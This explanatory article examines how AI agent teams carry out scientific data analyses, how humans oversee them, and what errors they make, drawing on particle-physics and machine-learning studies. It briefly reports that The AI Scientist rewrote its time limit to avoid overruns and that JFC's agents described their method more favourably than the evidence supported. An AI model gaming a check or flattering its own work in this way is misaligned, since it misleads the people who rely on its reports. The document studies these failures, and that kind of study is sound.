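# Human oversight and error detection in autonomous multi-agent scientific data analysis

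## What is an autonomous multi-agent data analysis?

An autonomous multi-agent data analysis is a scientific analysis in which a team of AI agents plans the work, writes and runs the code, estimates the uncertainties and drafts the report, all of which a researcher would otherwise do. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude) that pursues a goal over many steps by running code and using tools. A multi-agent system has several agents with separate roles and instructions, which pass work to one another. "Autonomous" means that no person has to write code or choose the next step between the research question and the finished result. People may still contribute before, during and after the run, and anyone judging the result has to know what they supplied.

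Computer scientists have tried to automate discovery since at least the early 1970s, but the older programs each handled a narrow task. In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described a system that covers the whole sequence for machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, changes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, for less than $15 a paper. People still wrote the small working experiment that each run started from, and Lu and colleagues advised readers to check the code by hand before trusting any result. A later version, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, can write its own starting code. One of its papers scored high enough to be accepted at a leading machine-learning conference's workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions.

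The other early system, data-to-paper, is closer to ordinary data analysis because it works on existing data. Ifargan and four co-authors published it in NEJM AI in December 2024. People supply a dataset, a written description of it and, in some runs, the research goal. One agent then works through 17 fixed steps while another comments on its drafts and conventional programs test its code and output. The researchers checked by hand ten papers that the system produced from two simple public datasets, and found major errors in two of the papers. They also gave it the goal of a published study that compared several ways of predicting how deep a breathing tube should go in a child, and nine runs in ten failed. When they reduced the number of models to compare, the error rate dropped to between 10 and 20%. These rates are no guide to present systems, because the language models were of the GPT-3.5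 and GPT-4 generations, but newer systems may still become much less reliable when a question is made slightly broader.

Many more systems have appeared since. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, passed a conference's double-blind review, though people contributed to them to varying degrees. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research, reports that its system beat the best published result on 86 of 107 machine-learning problems, with audits that re-ran the code and compared it with the written method. The developers themselves reported both the results and the audits. Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, has released a successor, *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which can either assist a researcher or carry out research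 from end to end.

### One analysis, stage by stage

A measurement from particle physics illustrates the sequence. The Higgs boson sometimes decays into two tau leptons, heavier relatives of the electron, and physicists want to know whether this happens as often as theory predicts. They report the signal strength, which is the observed rate divided by the predicted rate, so a value of 1 means agreement. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) asked their system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), to make this measurement. Their short prompt gave the goal and the location of public data from the CMS detector at CERN.

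In JFC, an orchestrator agent divides the work and assigns it to other agents, but does not write analysis code or read full data files. For each stage, it starts an executor agent, which writes and runs the analysis code and saves a written document to disk. Reviewing agents check that document and can send the work back. The next stage cannot begin until they pass it.

The executor first writes a plan. It looks up two or three published analyses of the same kind, lists the processes that produce the signal and those that imitate it (the background), and proposes which collision events to keep. It also lists the sources of systematic uncertainty, which comes from the method, instrument or model and which more data alone does not remove, and specifies which data must stay hidden. Particle physicists hide the data that decide the result until they have settled the method, a practice called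 blinding, so that nobody can steer the analysis, knowingly or not, towards the answer they want. A panel of four agents reviews the plan.

The executor then moves to data inspection, where it lists the samples, checks their quality and ranks the available variables. In the selection stage, it writes rules to keep likely Higgs events and estimates how much background passes them. Many measurements also need a correction at this stage, because a detector misses some particles and measures the energies of others imprecisely. The executor checks the correction with a closure test, running the analysis on simulated data to see whether it recovers the known input.

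The statistical model is a formula for how many events each part of the data should contain, given the signal strength and systematic uncertainties. The executor fits it to artificial data before fitting it to any real data from the hidden region. In a signal injection test, the executor adds an artificial signal of known size and checks whether the fit measures that size correctly. Five agents review this stage. One judges the physics, another checks the work against the field's conventions one by one, and a third proposes improvements. A fourth runs programmed tests on the figures for impossible results such as negative event counts, and a fifth verifies the references. An arbiter agent reads their findings and decides whether the work passes, the executor must revise it, or the problem must go to a person or back to an earlier stage.

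After this, the executor looks at the hidden data for the first time, but only at a random tenth of them. Following another round of review, the workflow halts at a human gate until a person approves, asks for changes or stops it. If the person approves, the executor unblinds the analysis, which means it looks at the full data, and fits the signal strength. Other agents write and typeset a note that interprets the fitted value, comparing it with the prediction and stating how far the uncertainties allow a conclusion.

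### Why the work is split

A single agent could in principle do all of this in one long session. One drawback is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and tends to overlook instructions buried in long text. Moreno and colleagues saw agents keep using fixed font sizes in plots despite explicit instructions not to. JFC therefore starts every agent as a new process with no memory of earlier work and gives it only the documents its task requires. Each step in data-to-paper also receives only a chosen subset of the earlier products. Ifargan and colleagues adopted this approach to reduce the fabrications that can arise when relevant and irrelevant material mix.

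Splitting the work between agents also allows each to have specialised instructions. The figure-checking agent in JFC works through 35 programmed checks, which would only clutter the instructions of the agent that builds the statistical model.

The remaining reason to divide the work among agents is to get a fresh reader. People who have just written an analysis tend to read what they meant, and the same worry applies to an agent whose context is full of its own reasoning. The physics reviewer in JFC receives only the original prompt and the document under review. Moreno and colleagues withhold the method documents, the checklists and all earlier reviews so that it reads as an outside referee would. Its independence is limited, because the executor, the reviewers and the arbiter all run on the same underlying model. A reviewer doesn't see the executor's notes, but it has the same training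 and probably many of the same gaps. Dividing the work can also lose information, because the agents in JFC communicate only through written documents and a shared log. If the executor does something without writing it down, a later agent can find out only by going back to the code.

### Where the expert stands

Systems differ most in when a human expert looks at the work. There are three basic arrangements.

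When an expert is involved at every step, the agent makes an attempt, the expert comments in detail, and the agent tries again. According to Moreno and colleagues, Anthony Badea and colleagues worked this way when they made a measurement with archived data from LEP, an earlier collider at CERN. The "copilot" mode of data-to-paper is similar, since a person can add comments after the reviewing agent finishes with a step.

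When an expert reviews the work at one or a few gates, the agents work alone in between. In JFC, the gate comes just before unblinding. The expert receives a summary of the draft, the outcome of the agents' review, the result on a tenth of the data and a checklist of seven criteria, along with the location of every underlying file. The protection this gives depends a good deal on whether the expert opens the files or reads only the summary.

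In some systems, an expert is involved only at the end, once the paper is finished. The expert then has to work out which choices the agents made and whether other choices would have changed the answer. The "autopilot" runs of data-to-paper work this way, as does The AI Scientist as Lu and colleagues first presented it.

The arrangement is a property of the run, since the same model can serve in any of them. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes a similar point by applying its role labels to a combination of system and task, never to a base model. It distinguishes assistants, whose every output a person verifies; collaborators, whose proposals a person filters and validates; and "scientists", which carry out the full research cycle with minimal direction. Evaluators, which judge the output of the others, form a separate category.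 A claim that a model "can do" an analysis is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who oversaw the run and when.

### What people put into an autonomous run

Human expertise also enters by routes that the word "autonomous" tends to hide.

- The prompt may contain method as well as a question. For a JFC measurement of how jets of particles split, it named the algorithm, the coordinates and the level to which the agents should correct the data.
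- Method documents pass on what a research group would teach a new student. Those in JFC set out the stages of an analysis and the standard sources of systematic uncertainty, with the reasons for them.
- Prepared data save the agents a difficult and error-prone part of the work. A physicist, Yen-Jie Lee, gave Moreno and colleagues preprocessed data and simulations from ALEPH, one of the LEP detectors. The datasets for data-to-paper came with written descriptions.
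- Tools embody decisions about good practice. Moreno and colleagues prescribed the software packages, forbade several common alternatives and, for the ALEPH analyses, added a searchable library of papers from two LEP experiments. Ifargan and colleagues programmed guardrails against common coding and statistical mistakes.
- Approval at a gate can carry instructions. A person who asks for changes in JFC sends the executor back to work with the request as new input.
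- The choice of which runs to report comes last, and readers can seldom check it from the published result.

These inputs limit what a success demonstrates, but they do not make the result worthless, and a doctoral student gets most of them too. Some matter more than their size suggests. Ifargan and colleagues found that a less explicit research goal or data description could increase errors in the analysis.

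Selection is a particular reason to doubt reported success rates. For the workshop test of The AI Scientist, people filtered the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts, chosen partly because the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues reply that without filtering the system would have produced the same papers, among others, at greater total cost. This fairly defends the claim that a machine wrote the accepted paper, but one in three is still not a reliable success rate, because all three submissions had already passed a human check of their code. ScientistTwo has a milder form of the problem. Nam and colleagues state how many problems they tried, but their public gallery holds 86 papers, exactly the number of successes.

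### Execution, method and claim errors

Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether opening on Sundays has raised weekly takings, and an agent analyses the till records. The analysis can go wrong in three ways.

In an execution error, the program does not do what the plan requires. For example, the till records 3 April as 03/04, the script reads it as 4 March, and the sales are assigned to the wrong week. In a method error, the program follows the plan, but the plan does not answer the question. The agent might compare December, when the shop opened on Sundays, with November, when it did not, so that the result includes the effect of Christmas shopping. In a claim error, the calculation is correct but does not support the conclusion drawn from it. For instance, the agent reports that Sunday opening works because takings rose by 2%, although they ordinarily vary by 5% from week to week.

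All of these errors can be silent, meaning that the program keeps running and the output looks plausible. Some execution errors are obvious, as when a script crashes because it refers to a column that does not exist. But when data-to-paper was given a dataset on infections among healthcare workers, it merged two files wrongly or mishandled the time intervals, and wrote complete papers on the distorted data. A person corrected this with short comments. The AI Scientist made a method error when it sometimes changed the measure of performance and then compared the new score with a baseline on the old measure. In one data-to-paper run on health survey data, the statistics were sound, but the paper drew conclusions that neither the analysis nor the dataset could support.

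Checks can also contain errors. In the Higgs analysis, JFC's agents wrote a test of how well the statistical model fitted the data. The code ran without raising an error, but a mistake in it made every fit look almost perfect until an agent replaced the test.

A program that runs is weak evidence of a correct result, and agents make it weaker. When an experiment in The AI Scientist crashed, the system returned the error message to the coding agent, which could repair the code and try again up to four times. Such a loop removes crashes. It has no similar effect on wrong answers, which produce no error message, and a repair may only get rid of the symptom: when experiments overran their time limit, The AI Scientist sometimes rewrote the limit instead of speeding up the code. Bayes' rule shows what is left of the evidence:

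odds of being correct, given that it runs = prior odds × P(runs | correct) / P(runs | wrong)

In a hypothetical case where 98% of correct analyses and 90% of wrong ones run after repairs, the likelihood ratio is about 1.09, so a successful run raises the probability that an analysis is correct from 50% to only about 52%. Shifting the odds much further requires a test that wrong analyses usually fail. Closure and signal injection tests can do this for some errors because the right answer is known in advance.

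## Can these systems reach correct results without an expert?

These systems can reach correct results without an expert on some tasks, mainly those where researchers have published similar analyses for the agents to follow. Their success rate is much harder to determine. Estimating it requires running a system many times on questions whose answers it cannot look up, and people other than its developers should judge the results. The most ambitious demonstration, JFC's work on particle-physics data, meets none of these conditions. Results are less favourable in studies that meet some of them.

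### Nine measurements by JFC

Moreno and colleagues present six analyses that JFC carried out with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five used data from ALEPH, and the sixth, the Higgs measurement, used data from CMS. Each analysis started from a prompt and JFC's method documents and went through every stage from the plan to the written note. The team ran each prompt once, and a run took about ten hours on a subscription that costs about $200 a month.

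Four of the analyses produced numbers that have a published counterpart, nine numbers in all. For each one, Moreno and colleagues calculate the pull, which is the difference between the two values divided by their combined uncertainty:

pull = (JFC value − published value) / √(JFC uncertainty² + published uncertainty²)

If both uncertainties are realistic, a pull larger than 2 in either direction should occur about once in twenty comparisons. The fourth column below shows JFC's uncertainty divided by the published one.

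| Quantity | Published value | JFC value | Ratio of uncertainties | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 13 | −0.6 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | 2.9 | −3.4 |
| Peak cross-section for Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 12 | +1.3 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 21 | −0.7 |
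| Share of hadronic Z decays that produce bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 16 | −0.1 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 22 | −0.6 |
| Signal strength of Higgs decays to tau leptons | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 2.8 | +0.2 |

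Eight of the nine pulls are below 2 in size. The exception is the width of the Z boson, a heavy particle that LEP produced by colliding electrons with positrons. The production rate peaks at a collision energy of about 91 GeV, and the width describes how broad that peak is. According to Moreno and colleagues, the share of events that survived JFC's selection varied with the collision energy, and the agents did not fully correct for this away from the peak. The width depends largely on the ratio between the off-peak and peak rates, so the fitted value came out 1.8% too small, although the agents had stated an uncertainty of 0.5%.

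The other eight results deserve less credit than a simple count would give them, because JFC's uncertainties are roughly 3 to 22 times as large as the published ones, and a large uncertainty makes a small pull easy to get. Among the eight ALEPH numbers, the Z width is the only one for which JFC came within a factor of four of the published precision, and the only one that disagrees. The value for the strong force is almost 10% too low but counts as agreeing because its uncertainty is about 17%. Moreno and colleagues warn against treating this value or the Higgs result as precise.

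A result with a large uncertainty can still be useful. JFC's count of light neutrino types, 2.86 ± 0.17, is far less precise than the published one. But it is about five or more standard deviations from both two and four, which is enough to answer whether there are three types.

The nine comparisons also provide less evidence than nine independent tests would. Four of them come from a single analysis of the Z boson, where one mistake can affect several numbers. Most of the ALEPH comparisons are with ALEPH's own published values, which come from the same detector and probably from many of the same collisions. The pull formula treats the two uncertainties as independent, so it makes the pull too small where both analyses share the same chance fluctuations. The comparison omits the share of Z decays that produce charm quarks and a second determination of the strong force, both of which the prompts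 asked for.

### Why agreement shows little in the Higgs case

The Higgs measurement has one of the smallest pulls in the table. JFC found a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13 (1 means agreement with theory), and CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same kind of decay. The two results differ by 0.19 and their combined uncertainty is √(1.13² + 0.41²), or about 1.20, so the pull is about 0.16.

The apparently excellent agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct, because very different results would also have passed. With the same uncertainty, any value within 2.4 of the published one has a pull below 2, so anything from about −1.4 to 3.4 would have passed. That range includes 0, which would mean that the Higgs boson never decays to tau leptons, and 3, which is three times the predicted rate.

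The agents did produce another value that passes. Their first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, which has a pull of about −0.5. In that fit, they had assigned an arbitrary 35% uncertainty to the size of the largest top-quark background, although they had already measured this background in a separate sample of events. When they connected that measurement to the fit, the signal strength rose to 1.20. The comparison with CMS could not have revealed the problem, because both results pass. Moreno and colleagues repeated the analysis once with a different model, Claude Fable 5, and got a slightly negative result, which would also have passed.

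The agents made the correction after seeing the result, and they could have known what to expect because their prompt named two CMS publications to follow loosely. A person or program that looks for mistakes only while the answer seems wrong will tend to stop at the expected one, so the final value of 1.20 is not an independent prediction. The change itself was sensible, since a measured background is better than a guessed one, and the Z width shows that the agents did not force every number into agreement.

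The evidence that the agents did the fit itself correctly is better. Rebuilding the statistical model in Combine, the software CMS uses, gave nearly the same signal strength, 1.17. This largely rules out an error in the fitting software, but it does not test the model's inputs, because a wrong background estimate would give the same wrong answer in both programs.

The data explain only part of the wide uncertainty. JFC had about 11.5 inverse femtobarns of collisions (the unit physicists use to count them), against 19.7 in the published CMS analysis at the same energy. Moreno and colleagues estimate that with as much data and simulation as CMS, and systematic uncertainties as small, JFC's expected uncertainty would have fallen from 1.20 to about 0.65, still about 1.6 times the published figure. They attribute the remainder to the method and design of the analysis. In their short paper on the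 measurement, the agents judged their method more favorably. They attributed the limited precision to the partial dataset and the use of a single decay channel "rather than" the method, although the published value of 1.01 comes from the same single channel.

### A result with nothing to compare it with

One ALEPH analysis had no published value to match. When a quark leaves a collision, it radiates other particles, which form a narrow spray called a jet. The Lund jet plane plots these splittings by the angle between the two branches and the sideways momentum of the weaker one. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider had measured it in proton collisions, but as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had measured it in electron-positron collisions. From about 1.3 million events, JFC found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 splittings along the main branch on each side of the event.

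The agents tested how much this average depends on the correction for detector effects. Replacing the correction's starting assumptions with those of newer simulation programs changed the average by at most 0.02%, rebuilding the whole correction to match each program changed it by less than 0.7%, and a different mathematical method gave an answer within 0.2%. These checks make an error in the mathematics of the correction less likely. They are weaker evidence that the detector is modeled correctly, because every version of the correction relies on the only available sample with a full simulation of how ALEPH responds to particles.

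The measured density of splittings is also 9 to 18% higher than modern simulation programs predict, even though physicists adjusted such programs to match other LEP measurements. Someone needs to explain this discrepancy. Perhaps the other measurements did not constrain this feature well and JFC has found something useful, but a mistake in the selection or correction could produce the same offset.

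Moreno and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate measurement and ask others to verify it. Data from a second detector would be a natural first check. JFC had already attempted the same measurement on data from DELPHI, another LEP experiment, using the older Claude Opus 4.6, but Moreno and colleagues do not present the numbers from that run. Until someone reproduces the ALEPH result, it shows that agents can complete a new measurement but not that they can do so correctly.

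### How autonomous were the runs?

Moreno and colleagues claim that no human input entered an analysis between the prompt and the approval gate before unblinding. This claim is narrower than the word "autonomous" suggests, and humans contributed substantially before and after that interval.

The Higgs prompt included much more than the goal and the location of the data. It included instructions to sort events into categories, include a category for one way of producing Higgs bosons, and fit all the categories together. It also specified which data to use to estimate one of the main backgrounds. Finally, it included a warning that the public dataset lacked some efficiency corrections, and an instruction to allow a 10 to 15% uncertainty on the Z background for that reason. Physicists learn to make this kind of allowance from analyses that go wrong. Without that instruction, the agents might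 have claimed too much precision or might have worked the problem out themselves, and it is impossible to tell which from a single run that included it.

The same applies to the documents on method and conventions, the prescribed software and, for ALEPH, the data a physicist had already processed. Moreno and colleagues leave comparing detailed and minimal instructions for future work, so their results don't show how much of the success is due to the agents. Someone without the expertise to write such documents could still reuse theirs for a similar measurement. For a different kind of measurement, an expert would probably have to write new ones.

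People were involved again at the end, when a person had to approve each unblinding and a period of human review and revision followed. Moreno and colleagues report how long this took. They credit the agents with the change to the Higgs fit, but otherwise do not separate the corrections that people asked for from those the agents made unprompted. They examined only the Higgs and Lund plane analyses closely, and state that they have not vetted all the analyses to the standard of their own published work. Eight of the nine numbers in the table come from the other analyses.

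JFC shows that agents with good instructions and prepared data can carry a standard analysis to a plausible result without a physicist directing each step. However, one run per analysis is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompt can lead to markedly different analyses.

### Particle physics with a hidden answer

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring such a rate. It draws ten tasks from four published CMS searches for supersymmetric particles, which are hypothetical. In each task, an agent has to predict how many events one such particle would add to each bin of a published histogram. The agent reads the paper, simulates the particle's production and decay, simulates the detector, applies the paper's selection rules and fills in the bins. The CMS paper omits some details, and the public software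 only approximates what CMS used, so the agent has to make some choices itself.

Faroughy and colleagues tested six agents. Each was a language model running in an ordinary coding program, without JFC's reviewers or method documents. Every agent attempted each task three times, with up to two and a half hours per attempt. A program compared the predictions with reference values that were not in the agent's workspace. Some of these values are public, so the instructions forbade copying them, and another language model searched the records of each run for signs of copying.

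The score is a relative distance between the predicted number of events ŷ and the reference number y in each bin k:

d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² )

A perfect prediction has d = 0. If every bin is 33% too high, d = 0.33, and if every bin is double the correct value, d = 1. An empty histogram also scores 1. Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the worst score that a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 had obtained on any of the tasks.

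No agent came close to passing reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged below 0.33 across its attempts on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7 on its own did so on two. On six tasks, no agent averaged below 0.33. Opus 4.7 averaged above 1 on two tasks, so a blank histogram would have been more accurate.

Most of the trouble was in the total number of events. The expected number in a bin is roughly a product:

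events in bin = size of dataset × production rate × decay probability × fraction of simulated events that land in the bin

A mistake in any of the first three factors multiplies every bin by the same amount without changing the histogram's shape. On one task, Opus 4.7 got the shape almost exactly right, with an average distance of 0.04, but its distance on the event counts averaged 11.3, which corresponds to predicting about twelve times too many events. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each averaged a shape distance below 0.33 on seven of the ten tasks. Someone checking only whether the curve had a sensible shape would miss a factor of twelve that a physicist who knew roughly how many events to expect would notice at once.

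In the supervised runs, the agent wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and decided questions of convention. The supervised workflow also included comparing the final event counts with the reference values, which the unsupervised agents could not do. Part of the gap between the supervised and unsupervised results may therefore come from having the answer available and continuing until the numbers were close. The supervised runs do show that the tasks set by Faroughy and colleagues can be solved with the public tools.

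A longer time limit might have helped in some cases. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and fixed the code, but it submitted before the new simulation finished, so its answer came from the faulty version. Time was not usually the constraint, though, since Opus 4.7 took about 40 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 about 34, out of the 150 available.

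These results are compatible with JFC's. Collider-Bench covers simulation and event selection, with no real data to analyse, and its agents used a slightly older model, with less guidance and no review. JFC's agents might do better on the same tasks, but Moreno and colleagues report no such test. However, Collider-Bench has a criterion that a wrong answer can easily fail. Many more runs would have passed if Faroughy and colleagues had let the agents attach uncertainties as wide as the one on JFC's Higgs result and counted any answer within twice its uncertainty as a success.

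### When the agents must choose the method

A physicist measuring the Z boson can look up how others have done it, but research often starts with a question that has no established method and may have no reference number to check the result against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found researchers who had just answered such a question but had not yet made their answer public, gave the same question to an agent, and asked the researchers to referee the agent's paper.

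They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind JFC's main results, made one full attempt at each question. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and a separate allowance for computing, and it could start other agents to help.

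The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

Referees also mark papers down for dull questions and bad writing, so a low score does not necessarily mean the results are wrong. These two papers had plenty of bad writing, but the technical work was mostly sound. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired nearly every fault in their computing environment, and abandoned attractive claims when their own tests went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers found a few minor results interesting.

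The reasoning from the experiments to the conclusion was faulty. The agent working on tables tried and rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no method of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The calculations may well have been right, but six failed approaches do not show that a seventh would fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents relied heavily on small sets of examples that they had invented or picked by hand, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

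The design of the study may have encouraged some of this. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer, so a grand negative conclusion was one of the few ways to finish. The referees also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the runs, however, they asked twelve collaborators to estimate the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median was 30%. Nearly all the collaborators also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they could not resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

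People intervened three times, mostly in the agents' favour. They patched a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions supplied expertise about the research questions, so these runs are a purer test of whether agents can work without an expert than JFC's were.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in case the previous model or the software around it had caused the earlier problems. This agent found and used a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally, which was clearly better than the invented ones. It managed its resources badly in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving little for testing the best one properly. They judged that, once again, the experiments were too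 small to settle the question and the agent had contributed nothing new. They plan further runs with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result from that model would be hard to interpret.

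## What errors do they make, and why are the errors hard to see?

Comparing a finished result with a published one can show that an analysis went wrong, but seldom where. The most detailed account of the errors themselves comes from *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026). These physicists had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeat two published CMS measurements, checked its work at every stage, and then searched its session records for mistakes. Codex ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than the models behind JFC and the NeurIPS experiments. They supervised a single agent, not a team, but it did the work of an executor, selecting events, simulating the detector, running the fits and estimating the uncertainties.

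### A supervised reanalysis of CMS data

Both measurements are of the cross section of the J/psi, which expresses how often collisions produce the particle. The J/psi is short-lived, consists of a charm quark and its antiquark, and can decay into two muons. Some J/psi particles form directly in the collision, and physicists call these prompt. Others come from heavier particles that contain a bottom quark and travel a short distance before they decay. Codex separated the two groups by fitting the mass of each muon pair together with the distance between the collision and the point where the muons appeared.

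The data came from collisions of protons in 2010 and lead nuclei in 2011. Neither public release included the simulations needed for the measurements, so Codex set up CMS software from those years and ran its own. For the lead data, it had to place simulated J/psi decays inside simulated collisions full of other particles.

For protons, the ratio of the new cross section to the published one averaged 1.000 over 39 intervals of momentum and angle, with a spread of 0.215. An average that close to 1 is partly luck, because the 11% uncertainty in the size of the dataset could shift all 39 ratios together, and scatter alone would typically move their average by about 3%. The average also leaves out five of the 44 published intervals, because they had too little data or simulation or because the fit failed.

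For lead, the ratio averaged 1.158 over six intervals, with a spread of 0.225, and was above 1 in five of them. The uncertainties are wide enough to cover the differences. But five of the six intervals divide the same 988 muon pairs in two different ways, so they are not independent. Nobody has validated the corrections for how well the detector finds muons in crowded lead collisions, so the 16% excess could come from chance or a missing correction.

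These figures describe the agent and its supervisors together, because the physicists caught mistakes before they reached the final numbers.

### What went wrong along the way

Cui and colleagues describe three failures that recurred.

The agent sometimes carried a convention from one analysis into the other without flagging it. The proton analysis measures a particle's travel distance from the average position of the crossing beams, while the lead analysis measures it from the collision point in that event. Code with the wrong starting point runs normally, and the fit still divides the J/psi particles into prompt and non-prompt, though probably in the wrong proportions. Other conventions can cause much larger errors. An interval that covers both ends of the detector is twice as wide as one that covers a single end, so dividing by the wrong width changes the cross section by a factor of two.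 About 6% of J/psi particles decay into two muons. Some papers multiply the cross section by this fraction and others do not, and confusing the two changes the result by a factor of about 17.

Language models may be prone to such slips because they default to whatever is most common in their training data. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists this tendency among six recurring failures. The study's six-agent pipeline attempted four machine-learning papers, and three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation.

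Codex also relied too much on numerical convergence. A fitting program searches for the parameter values that best describe the data and reports whether it has found them. Codex tended to accept a fit because the program reported convergence, without looking at the plot. It could then miss a poorly described tail on the mass peak, a parameter stuck at the edge of its allowed range or a background of the wrong size. A fit can converge even when the model describes the data poorly, because the program only finds the best parameter values for the model it was given.

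Numerical checks helped when a fault produced a suspicious number. In one of the lead intervals, a background component shrank to zero, which left another parameter undetermined and made the uncertainty artificially small. An automated check found this, and the agent removed the component and recalculated the uncertainty. The fitted count of 256 particles changed by less than 0.01. Faults that show only in a figure are harder for these systems to find. Moreno and colleagues also found that JFC's agents left some "fully nonsensical" plots.

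The remaining failure was uncritical use of archived data. An agent may process any file that opens, without checking what was removed from it earlier. The lead release contains only the more glancing half of the collisions, because CMS filtered the data when it reprocessed them. Codex established this from an old configuration file during a physicist-guided audit. The most obvious CMS paper to compare against divides its results into different groups, none of which the release fully covers, so the team chose another published measurement that did match. If the team had compared its glancing collisions with the published head-on ones, every program would still have run normally, even though the comparison was meaningless.

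Some errors change only a measurement's uncertainty, not its central value. According to Cui and colleagues, an unguided agent may count several candidates from one simulated collision as independent evidence, which makes the simulation look more precise than it is. It may combine overlapping variations of a model as if they were unrelated. When no calibration exists for some effect, it may enter an uncertainty of zero without reporting it. A reader who only compares the central value with an expected one will miss all of these errors.

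### Why 64 errors do not give an error rate

After finishing both analyses, Cui and colleagues reviewed the saved transcripts and execution logs and compiled a sample of 64 errors. They counted each error once, even if it was discussed repeatedly, and assigned it one main category. They excluded routine debugging, informative failed tests and external service outages.

The sample is retrospective and not exhaustive, so it does not give an error rate, which would also require the number of decisions in which an error could have occurred. The sample also excludes errors that nobody has noticed yet. The proportions between categories are uncertain because a wrong definition that the physicists discussed at length leaves more evidence in a transcript than an uncertainty that nobody mentioned.

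This problem is worse in automated counts. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI agents doing research tasks, identifies 688 errors using error messages and phrases such as "let me correct". Of the 462 errors by Claude, 310 were steps that visibly failed, and the other 152 came from a search for such phrases. Only one of the 688 errors is classified as a fabrication of data, citations or tool outputs. But an invented number that no agent later retracts would produce neither an error message nor such a phrase, so the count is weak evidence that fabrication is rare.

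Measuring an error rate requires judging ordinary output as well as known failures. *Between the Commits* (2026) does this for software written entirely by AI models. It reports at least one inaccurate component in 21.6% of Codex's responses and 23.0% of Claude's. AI models made these judgments, which were calibrated against human ones. Claude was accurate in 91.1% of its explanations of how something worked, but in only 79.4% of its proposals for fixing a design. These figures do not carry over directly to data analysis. In software, a wrong statement often comes to light when the next test fails, but a wrong assumption about a background may never cause a failure.

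### A result 11.5 times too small

A single wrong number in the J/psi analysis illustrates how a silent error works. The cross section in an interval is

cross section = number of J/psi particles / (luminosity × acceptance × efficiency × width of the interval)

Luminosity measures how much collision data the sample represents. Acceptance is the fraction of decays in which both muons enter the usable part of the detector, and efficiency is the fraction of those that the detector records and the software reconstructs.

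CMS uses fast systems called triggers to decide which collisions to record, and different triggers were active at different times. The 2010 release represents 35.0 inverse picobarns in total, but Cui and colleagues used only events from one trigger that Codex could simulate. Codex added up the luminosity of the periods when that trigger was active and keeping every event that met its conditions, to get 3.04 inverse picobarns. An agent that used the total from the release's documentation would make the denominator 35.0 / 3.04, or about 11.5, times too large.

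In one interval of the proton data, the fit found about 437 prompt J/psi particles. The acceptance was 0.1075, and the published numbers imply an efficiency of about one third. The interval is 1 GeV wide in momentum and 1.8 units wide in rapidity, a measure of angle. With the luminosity converted to 3,040 inverse nanobarns, the calculation is

437 / (3,040 × 0.1075 × 0.333 × 1 × 1.8) ≈ 2.23

in nanobarns per GeV. CMS published 2.54. With 35,000 in place of 3,040, the result is 0.19.

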